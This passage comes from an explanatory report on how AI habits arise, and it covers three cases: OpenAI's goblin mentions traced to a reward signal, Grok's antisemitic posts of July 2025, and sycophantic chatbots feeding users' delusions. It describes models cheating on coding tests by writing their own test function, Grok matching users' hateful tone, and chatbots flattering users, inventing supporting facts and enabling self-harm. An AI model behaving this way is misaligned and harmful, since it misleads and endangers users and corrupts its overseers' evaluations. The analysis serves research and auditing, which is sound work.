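OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. In the April 2025 update, the main suspected cause had been a different signal, built from users' ratings.

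The subject of the task cannot explain this result, because both outputs in each comparison were for the same task. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI does not say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, at least 16 of 21 would favour creature words about 1.3% of the time. The investigators already suspected Nerdy because of the logs. The same result would be weak evidence if they had found it by searching through dozens of signals with no particular suspicion.

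The audit does not show that the words themselves raised the score. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout, and a signal for playfulness would then have scored them higher even without the goblins. A better test would compare pairs of answers that differ only in the word. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) ran a similar test on a reward model suspected of favouring the term "AI". For 1,000 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini wrote answers with similar content, with and without the term. The reward model preferred the version containing "AI" 76.9% of the time, while four reward models from other sources gave those versions lower scores on average. OpenAI reports no such test for "goblin".

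OpenAI also doesn't explain why the signal favoured these creatures. The Nerdy prompt called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, but a dragon metaphor would provide both as well as a goblin one. If a language model supplied the scores, its training may have contributed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models can favour answers typical of a particular language model's style. The effect was mostly small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in how they ranked answers on average and 4% to 16% for individual models. OpenAI concedes that the goblins may have appeared before GPT-5.1, so a reward model could have amplified an existing habit in this way, but this explanation is a guess that outsiders cannot check.

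Even so, OpenAI explained more about its model's habit than researchers have about the overuse of words such as "delve" in scientific writing. Wu and colleagues report that preference training plausibly contributes to that overuse, but that the exact mechanism is unsettled. The researchers who studied those words worked from published abstracts and model outputs, while OpenAI could look up how its own reward signals had scored each answer.

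### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in the context. To check whether the habit had spread beyond that prompt, it tracked mentions during training in samples with and without it. As mentions rose in samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

Suppose mentions rose from 4% to 8% of Nerdy samples and from 0.05% to 0.1% of the others, so that both rates doubled. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and adding s to a word's score multiplies the odds of that word by e^s, however likely it was before. Adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. We would therefore expect mentions to grow by the same proportion in both groups if the reward had strengthened a tendency that the model uses under every prompt.

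These samples came from training, so a fad among ChatGPT's users is not a good explanation for the increase. Another reward signal in the same training could still have favoured mentions of creatures in the samples without the Nerdy prompt. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would settle whether the Nerdy reward was responsible, but OpenAI reports no such run and says only that its evidence "suggests" a transfer from Nerdy training.

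In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each copy of a model on answers that mentioned goblins under a single system prompt, then counted how often it mentioned goblins under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under others.

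Another of their training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the habit it produced was mostly limited to that prompt. Goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under that sentence than under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues propose that every model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without instructions, and that habits spread further when the training prompt is close to that persona. They measured closeness by comparing activations before training. Across four behaviours, habits tended to stay more confined when the training prompt was further from the default, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

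This seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, since a habit learned under a distinctive nerdy persona should have stayed within that persona. But how far the habit spreads depends heavily on earlier training. Averaged over three prompts, models trained on goblins under one special prompt mentioned them in only 0.4% of answers under other prompts. When the models had first been trained on goblins with no system prompt, they already mentioned them in 46.4% of those answers, and the same training under a special prompt raised this to 68.0%. If OpenAI's models already had a slight general tendency to mention goblins, the Nerdy reward could have strengthened it everywhere.

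The goblin experiments also trained models to imitate example answers, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with a more harmful behaviour, training Qwen on coding problems that it could cheat on by supplying its own test function. After training under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer, Qwen cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and 53.6% under one that forbade cheating. Penalising changes in its behaviour under the default prompt during training cut cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested. In the goblin experiment, a similar penalty reduced Llama's mentions of goblins under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%.

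### Reused outputs and the return in GPT-5.5

A habit can also pass from one model to the next, because AI companies reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often, and retraining on its outputs strengthens the habit further. This loop can run without any reaction from users.

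Suppose 0.1% of answers mention a goblin, and the reward triples that rate each time OpenAI trains a model. If each model is trained on new examples written by people, its rate is 0.3%. If each is trained on the previous model's outputs instead, the first three models have rates of 0.3%, 0.9% and 2.7%. Removing the reward at that point would stop the growth, but the fourth model would still learn from examples in which 2.7% of answers mention goblins. OpenAI therefore had to remove the reward signal and also filter the creature words out of the training data for future models.

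When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". After investigating further, it added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list. The search shows that the data contained examples that could have fed the loop, but not how much they contributed to the habit. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train the model with and without those examples.

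OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This changed the system prompt at the start of some users' conversations but left the weights the same. If those users had then seen goblins mentioned as rarely as everyone else did, mentions across ChatGPT would have dropped by about two thirds.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. By this stage, the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, so retiring the personality could not remove it.

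Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt that suppresses the disposition but leaves it in the weights. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quoted the day before OpenAI published its explanation, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when a creature is clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the references back.

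### What inspection might have added

The investigation goes a long way towards answering the origin question, but it does not address the mechanism question of how the model comes to choose "goblin" in a particular answer. OpenAI already had a suitable tool. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, one showing an unwanted behaviour and one not. The goblin audit used much the same kind of pairs. For each feature in the model's activations, they estimated its contribution to an answer:

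> contribution ≈ (activity above the feature's average) × (effect of one more unit on the answer's log-probability)

Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, and one more unit would add 0.2 to the log-probability of the answer with a goblin and 0.05 to that of the plain answer. The feature therefore contributes 0.6 to the first and 0.15 to the second, a difference of 0.45. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked features by this difference, then tested the top ones by steering the model with them. They studied broad misbehaviour after training on bad health advice and, separately, excessive validation of users' beliefs. The same feature, associated with provocative language, ranked first in both cases.

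OpenAI could have run this comparison on mentions of goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt. If the same feature ranked highest in both settings, and removing it reduced the mentions in both, that would explain why they had grown in proportion. If the top features differed, OpenAI would have had reason to look for a second cause. A shared feature might also have responded to raccoons and pigeons, which would have let OpenAI find the whole family of creatures at once.

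Zhao and colleagues looked inside their models by replacing the trained model's activations, one layer at a time, with those of the untrained model, either over the system prompt or over the fixed markers that open the reply. Where the goblin habit had remained tied to its prompt, replacing the activations over the prompt reduced it substantially, while replacing those over the markers had little effect. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, where the habit had spread beyond its prompt, the opposite was true. This helps explain the spread, but a company that only wants to detect it can count mentions of goblins in answers given without the prompt.

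Internal features could be more useful for finding habits nobody has thought to count. OpenAI's investigation began when an employee happened to notice a few mentions of goblins. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used features from inside a language model to analyse large collections of text, and found "trigger" phrases that the model Tülu 3 had learned from its training data.

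Inspecting GPT-5.5 alone would probably not have revealed the role of the Nerdy reward, because the model had the habit without the personality. To learn why answers mentioning goblins earned a higher reward, researchers would have to examine whatever produced the scores. If that was another neural network, they could first try the easier test of replacing "goblin" with another word and scoring the answer again, then look inside the network for features that respond to creatures.

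## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and abused Jews in public posts on X. xAI blamed a few lines of text in Grok's instructions, whereas OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to a reward signal in training. In its full statement, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, xAI called the cause of Grok's posts "independent of the underlying language model".

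xAI has reasonable evidence that the instructions made the difference between one day and the next. But another model might have refused to write such posts under the same instructions, so the model still matters to the explanation.

### Sixteen hours on X

X users can tag @grok in a post, and Grok replies publicly in the same thread. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before the model. The update accidentally added old instructions to Grok's context. They told Grok to reflect the tone and context of a post in its reply, to reply like a human and keep things engaging, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI noticed the results the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., just over 16 hours after the update.

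The posts came after what PolitiFact describes as a troll account insulted children who had died in floods in Texas. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok claimed to identify the woman behind the account and made an antisemitic remark about the surname. When users asked what it meant, Grok replied with a series of stereotypes about Jews. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into making worse remarks.

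Each reply joined a public thread, where it could become part of the context for the next one. Grok explained its remark about the surname, so the remark must have reached the model again, either from the thread or in a user's question. Because Grok was instructed to match the tone of what it read, it would then have been matching its own earlier posts as well as other people's. xAI says the instructions reinforced whatever leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. CBS News reports that Grok several times posted that it had identified the wrong person and then returned to antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. This would fit a feedback loop, although chatbots also contradict themselves without one.

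The amount of abuse depended on how many people joined in, as it did in a later wave of image requests on X. Users sent Grok violent prompts about Will Stancil, a Minnesota political analyst. Grok used to refuse such prompts. Stancil had counted hundreds of replies by the end of the day, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok*.

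### Removing instructions to find a cause

xAI says it identified the harmful lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". Researchers can remove parts of the context just as they remove components inside a model, and for this they only need to be able to run the model.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a harmless example. A prompt asks how many hours two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle if together they place six pieces a minute. The researchers sampled five answers, and all five were 1. They then removed each part of the prompt in turn and counted how often the answer changed. When they removed the part that called for converting minutes to hours, the model usually answered 60.

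An engineer could test how one line of Grok's instructions affected its replies by taking a thread that had produced an antisemitic reply and running the model on it many times with all the old instructions, then many times without that line. The weights, the thread and the other instructions stay the same, so a consistent difference in the replies must come from removing the line. Comparing Grok's posts on 7 July with those on 8 July would give much weaker evidence, because the news and the users also changed overnight.

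If the bad reply is rare, counting may take a great many runs. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) instead takes a particular output and measures how much less likely it becomes when a component is missing:

> effect of a line = average log-probability of the reply's tokens with the line − the same average without it

Removing lines one at a time can still mislead an investigator. Suppose 20% of Grok's replies in hostile threads are antisemitic with all the old instructions and 1% with none of them. If the line about tone and the line about replying like a human can each produce most of the effect alone, removing either one might leave the rate at 18%, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Adding either line to a prompt with none of the old instructions would raise the rate from 1% to 18%, showing that both do.

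xAI named three lines as responsible: the one about causing offence, the one about tone and the one about replying like a human. It did not publish any rates or say whether it had removed the lines separately or together, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. After deleting the whole set, it replayed the threads that had triggered the bad replies to confirm that the problem was gone.

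xAI normally tests a new model by itself and then tests it again as part of @grok. Testing the model by itself could not have caught this problem, because the old instructions would not have been in the context. xAI does not say whether the code update went through the second kind of test.

### The other changes that week

xAI later blamed an instruction about offending people. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that this instruction does not appear in the history of the system prompts xAI publishes. Many people had first blamed a different instruction, which was in the published prompt. It told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI had added it over the weekend before the incident and deleted it on 8 July. Anyone who relied on the published prompts was therefore examining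 a real change, but could not have found the one xAI identified.

The weekend change may still have contributed. The Daily Dot's *Grok went on racist rampage across X* mentions strange replies from as early as 5 July, two days before the old instructions returned. In *No Grok No*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that xAI had also removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. xAI could have tested these changes as it tested the old instructions, but its statement does not mention doing so.

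The New York Times ran a similar test with the published prompts, putting 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's programming interface with system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version without these prompts was much more neutral. With the prompts, Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion, so they did not fully determine its politics. The test covered ordinary political questions and did not include the unpublished prompt lines or the hostile threads of 8 July.

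### How far the cause was independent of the model

Read narrowly, xAI's claim is that the update did not alter the model, which is plausible. xAI says no other service using its models was affected, and Mowshowitz heard that Grok was behaving normally in private chats. But those chats lacked both the public threads and the old instructions, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

A later case shows how much a product's settings can affect its output. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how strongly Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Over two weeks in October 2025, its average score on the website rose from 33 to 71, while its score through the programming interface stayed at about 25. The change was probably in the website rather than in the model that both used, but only xAI could confirm this.

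A broader reading of the claim is that the instructions would have had this effect on any model. xAI's ablations could not show that, because they all used Grok. The invented figures below give the share of antisemitic replies in hostile threads for Grok and for a model that refuses to copy abuse.

| Model | Without the old instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 1% | 20% |
| A model that refuses to copy abuse | 1% | 2% |

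The old instructions add 19 percentage points for Grok and one for the other model. The two models show no difference under ordinary instructions but differ by 18 points under the old ones, so a company that tested both only under ordinary instructions would find them equally safe.

Most of Grok's antisemitic replies in this example required both the instructions and a model that would follow them that far. The real posts also required the threads and the absence of a filter that would have blocked them. Which of these people call "the cause" depends on what they are comparing. If they compare Grok on Monday with Grok on Tuesday, they would name the instructions, which changed while the model, if xAI is right, did not. They would name the model if they compared Grok with a better-behaved chatbot given the same threads and instructions. Both answers can be correct, and an engineer could have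 prevented most of the posts by changing either the instructions or the model.

Nobody quoted in the coverage had tried the old instructions on other models. Mowshowitz was very confident, based on experience, that the published weekend line would not have done anything like this to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, also doubted that the published line was enough. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he thought a change in training or a combination of factors was more likely. Both commented before xAI revealed the old instructions, which weakens their objection.

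The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six chatbots between August and October 2025 to test how well they detect it. Claude scored 80 points and Grok 21, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. The League tested finished products, so part of the gap could come from their system prompts.

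Some evidence suggests that Grok also copied hostile users at other times. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. Software flagged only 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic. These tended to come when a user had asked Grok to play a character or had written abusively, and Grok matched the tone. Grok's regular instructions may have encouraged this, so the finding does not isolate the effect of the weights.

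The dataset covers July, but the software flagged no attacks on people's identity. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them. A researcher with only the surviving posts could easily underestimate what happened on 8 July. xAI's production logs would be a much better record.

### Threads without a bigoted post

xAI's account also depends on users having supplied the hostility. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But the historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok itself had started one of the most widely shared exchanges, with no earlier bigoted post in the thread, and had carried on while several users argued against it. *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a TechCrunch report, quotes this objection. If Johnston is right, matching the tone of the thread cannot explain that case.

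The line about causing offence might explain the abuse, or Grok might have picked up the hostility from posts outside the thread. Some users thought Grok was drawing on far-right troll accounts. Screenshots cannot show which explanation is right, because they don't show everything in the context, and Mowshowitz notes that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions. xAI could rerun the exchange from its logs without the old lines and see whether Grok still began the abuse.

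xAI had a commercial interest in how it described the cause. It released Grok 4 that same week, and Musk said Grok would soon be in Tesla cars. A fault in a deleted block of text is less worrying to customers than a fault in the model. On 8 July, before it had finished investigating, xAI had said that users' posts helped it find where "training could be improved". This interest does not make the later account false, but it is a reason to ask for the ablation results.

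Musk's remark about compliance also describes a disposition of Grok's, which interpretability could help explain. xAI could run Grok on the same thread with and without the line about tone and copy activations from one run into the other. This might show whether the line weakened a refusal or led the model to treat hatred as another style to imitate. The answer would help xAI decide how to retrain the model so that a similar instruction would do less damage.

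### Grok 4's surname

Soon after Grok 4 came out, users found that it sometimes gave its surname as "Hitler". xAI confirmed the problem in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, and explained that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet when users asked for one. It found the viral story about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game character, and based its answer on that.

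This feedback loop ran through published text. People wrote about Grok's posts of 8 July, a search engine found what they had written, and the results entered the context of a newer model. This required no retraining, and it could happen even if the person asking about the surname had never used Grok before. Reports of the newer model's answers could also lead it to repeat them. TechIssuesToday describes a screenshot in which Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, based its answer partly on recent posts reporting that Grok 4 Heavy gave that answer.

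Inspecting Grok 4's weights might have shown that it tended to search for information about itself and rely on the results, but not what those results would be, because they depended on what people had published that week. To check xAI's explanation, a tester could ask Grok 4 for its surname with search turned off, which would remove the search results from its context.

xAI dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt. It told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and later added that this applied "even when asked". Deleting Grok's original posts would not have been enough, because the news reports and screenshots remained online.

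xAI said it was also working on a fix to the underlying model for a different fault in Grok 4, its habit of looking up Musk's opinions before answering, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Retraining could also bring the surname story back. xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X, as the AI researcher Aaron Snoswell notes in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, so a later version could learn the story from its training data and repeat it without searching.

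## Long conversations that strengthen false beliefs

On 8 July 2025, Grok's public replies could become part of the context for its later ones. The same thing can happen in a private conversation, for months, with only one person taking part. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they may have discovered a new branch of mathematics, and the model replies that the idea is promising. The person returns more confident and describes the discovery as a fact. The context now contains both a more insistent message and the model's earlier agreement, and each can make further agreement more likely even though the weights have not changed.

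In early 2025, Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 similar ones.

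### The chat logs of 19 people

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some volunteered through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

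The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. The model was GPT-4o for 81% of the messages where the researchers could identify it.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a claim that the user's idea has historic importance. They then used a language model to score how well each code fitted every message, with the three preceding messages as context. By this measure, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, 37.5% attached grand significance to the user or the conversation, and 21.2% implied that the chatbot was sentient.

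These percentages may be too high. In 280 randomly drawn checks, the language model labelled the behaviour as present 49 times, while a majority of human readers did so 25 times. For the most serious topics, the researchers read every flagged message and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. They also encouraged the user in response to some of the 82 messages about violence towards others, but the paper gives the share as a third in one place and 17% in another.

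Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection from the chatbot may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both declare their love and stay longer.

The sample cannot show how common such delusions are, because the researchers chose only logs that contained them and nobody knows how many users the 19 people represent. The study also had no comparison group. Chatbots may flatter unharmed users just as often, in which case the amount of flattery would not explain why these users, and not others, developed delusions.

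Even complete logs lack part of the context. ChatGPT's export files include hidden system messages that can influence replies, but the researchers left these out of their analysis. Some context also carried over between conversations. One user had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted that message into new conversations.

### How user and chatbot influence each other

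Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 users to estimate who influenced whom. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then measured how well earlier messages predicted the next label. In their model, each delusional message makes later messages more likely to be delusional, and this effect fades with every turn. If delusional messages come close enough together, their effects add up.

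The strengths below are on a logarithmic scale, on which adding 0.69 doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion.

| Influence | Strength of one message | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

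A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own delusional replies had an effect that faded slowly, and on average they roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply. Much of what looks like flattery of the user may therefore be the chatbot staying consistent with what it has already written.

The model fitted the data significantly worse when the chatbot's influence on the user was removed from it. This is evidence of a loop but doesn't prove one, because Mehta and colleagues could only observe the order of messages. If someone spends an evening discussing a delusional theory with a chatbot, messages from both sides will endorse it one after another, whoever is influencing whom. It would be unethical to settle the question with an experiment that deliberately draws people into delusions.

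Researchers could test how a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones without involving human participants. They could replace the chatbot's earlier affirmations in a logged conversation with neutral answers, leave the user's messages unchanged and run the model again. They cannot test the chatbot's influence on the user this way, because the user's logged messages would not change in response to the neutral answers.

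### A spiral in a user who reasons well

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether flattery could mislead even someone who updates their beliefs correctly. Take again the harmless food that some people believe is poisonous, and a user who starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user says that the food is poisonous or that it is safe, choosing at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure it is poisonous, she says so 70% of the time.
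2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each fact points towards poison with a probability of 3/5 if the food is poisonous and 2/5 if it is safe.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports what the user just said, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

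In terms of odds, the rule is

> new odds of poison = old odds × (chance of this report if poisonous) / (chance of this report if safe)

A report that points to poison multiplies the odds by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and a report against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, three supporting reports in a row raise her belief from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%. Once she has heard 12 more reports for poison than against it, the odds are 1.5^12, or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

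An impartial chatbot rarely causes one. The food is in fact safe, so only 40% of its reports point towards poison, and the chance of their ever getting 12 ahead is (2/3)^12, or less than 0.8%. With a sycophantic chatbot, the chance depends on the user's current belief b. The next report will support poison with probability

> πb + 0.4(1 − π)

Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π between 50% and 70% for a range of leading models. When π is 50%, the formula exceeds one half once b is above 60%, so each reply is then more likely to strengthen the false belief than to weaken it. A single supporting report brings an undecided user to exactly 60%, and a second takes her above it.

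Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of several values of π. Catastrophic spirals were already more common at π = 0.1 than with an impartial chatbot, and at π = 1 they affected half of the users. A chatbot that invented random claims just as often caused fewer spirals, because the claims did not follow the user's opinion. At π = 0.8, some users quickly became sure of the falsehood and others of the truth, though all began undecided and talked to the same chatbot. As with the urn-based recommender, someone who knew the rule could predict how many users would come to believe the falsehood, but not which ones.

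A chatbot that reports only true facts can still mislead by choosing among them. When the user says the food is poisonous, a truthful sycophant can support her unless both facts point the other way. The chance that it has a supporting fact is

> 1 − 0.6² = 64%

Each fact has only a 40% chance of supporting her belief, but she treats each report as a random sample. With ten facts to choose from, the chance that at least one supports it would be 1 − 0.6^10, or more than 99%. In the simulations, which used two facts, truthfulness made spirals rarer, but they still increased with π.

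Knowing about sycophancy helps the user because she can discount agreement. Suppose she knows that π, the chance that a reply is sycophantic, is 50%, and she has just said that the food is poisonous. She would get a supporting reply 80% of the time if it were poisonous and 70% of the time if it were safe. Such a reply multiplies the odds by only 8/7, so her belief rises from 50% to 53%, rather than to the 60% she would reach if she thought the chatbot was impartial. The informed user in the simulations had to infer π from the replies. She had far fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery became easy to notice. A sycophant that selected true facts was harder for her to detect than one that made them up, so it misled her more often.

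The danger to the informed user is nevertheless small. Someone who starts undecided, and whose assumptions about a source are correct, will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most one time in 99. This limit follows from Bayes' rule and applies to the informed user's average rate over all the values of π she considers possible. The high rates come from users who calculate perfectly but wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. Real people may be less careful than either kind of user. Torres, for example, kept spiralling even after he came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy. But real people can also ask a friend or a doctor, while the simulated users learn only from the chatbot.

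### Replaying the conversations with other models

Most of the logged conversations were with GPT-4o. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how other models would answer the same people. From the logs of 18 users, they selected stretches of up to 20 messages that clearly showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours. This gave 677 test histories, of which 589 were unique, because the same stretch could be used for several behaviours.

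For each user message in a stretch, the tested model received everything that came before and wrote one reply, which another language model judged. The researchers then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so the tested model could not steer the conversation. They tested 16 models available in the spring of 2026. For three of the behaviours, the table gives the percentage of replies that showed each one, measured on a separate set of histories.

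| Model | Endorses a delusion | Implies it is sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 25.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
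| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 |

Newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on any of these three behaviours. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, seldom endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm, and a single safety score would hide this weakness.

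The original transcripts are a misleading baseline because the researchers chose stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, yet it endorsed delusions far less often when it answered the same messages again. GPT-5.4 still shows a large improvement over this second run of GPT-4o, which is a fairer comparison. But the test may understate the problem in real products because it leaves out their system prompts and memory.

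Single-question tests would miss much of this behaviour. In one conversation history, the user's last message was "Of course." Gemini 3.1 Pro replied with a map of the roles that "convergence beings" play in holding the multiverse together. A tester who hadn't seen the earlier messages would have no reason to use those two words as a safety test.

The length of the history also matters. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversations, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Every 100 extra messages raised the model's rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. They found no clear effect on sycophancy.

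Replaying a conversation cannot show how it would have gone with a different model from the start. If the chatbot had questioned the user's theory in its first reply, the user might never have written the later messages, or might have switched to a chatbot that agreed.

### Illness, drugs and self-selection

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review, notes that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their time into their delusions for over a century. A chatbot can therefore feature in a delusion without having caused it. If 300 of a service's million users would develop psychosis this year with or without the chatbot, and a third of them talk to it at length, the service would have 100 alarming transcripts even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

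Illness may also cause the long conversations. Someone who cannot sleep and is preoccupied with a grand idea may talk to a chatbot all night because it is always available. The length of the conversation and the strength of the belief would then rise together even if the chatbot were not strengthening the belief.

Unlike donated logs, medical records can be used to estimate how common AI-linked psychosis is among patients. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there and found that it was rare, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Dolan's *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (2026) reports that 61% of the cases were first episodes of psychosis. Chatbots may help bring on a first episode, or people becoming ill for the first time may be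 less able to recognise what is happening. The search could find cases only among people who sought care, and only if someone had mentioned the chatbot.

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose mania they attribute to drugs. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs may have started the episode, and the chatbot may have worsened it or delayed his recovery. The causes are harder to separate in Torres's case, because ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality and he took more of it on the chatbot's advice.

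The review *Characterizing the spiral* found that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. It leaves open whether AI triggers psychosis, amplifies it or merely becomes part of it. The answer may differ between people. Some of the harm could also require both the user's illness and the chatbot's flattery, just as user pressure and a compliant model were both necessary in the earlier food example.

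### Following the activations turn by turn

Interpretability can show how the model changes during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the activations that separates a model's usual helpful manner from other characters it can play. The researchers ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models and measured each model's position along this direction at every turn. The models stayed close to their usual manner when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious.

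In one conversation with Qwen 3 32B, a simulated user came to believe that they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience. As the user pressed on, the model drifted, and when the user mentioned worried relatives it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." The researchers then replayed the same user messages while limiting the drift with this formula:

> h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

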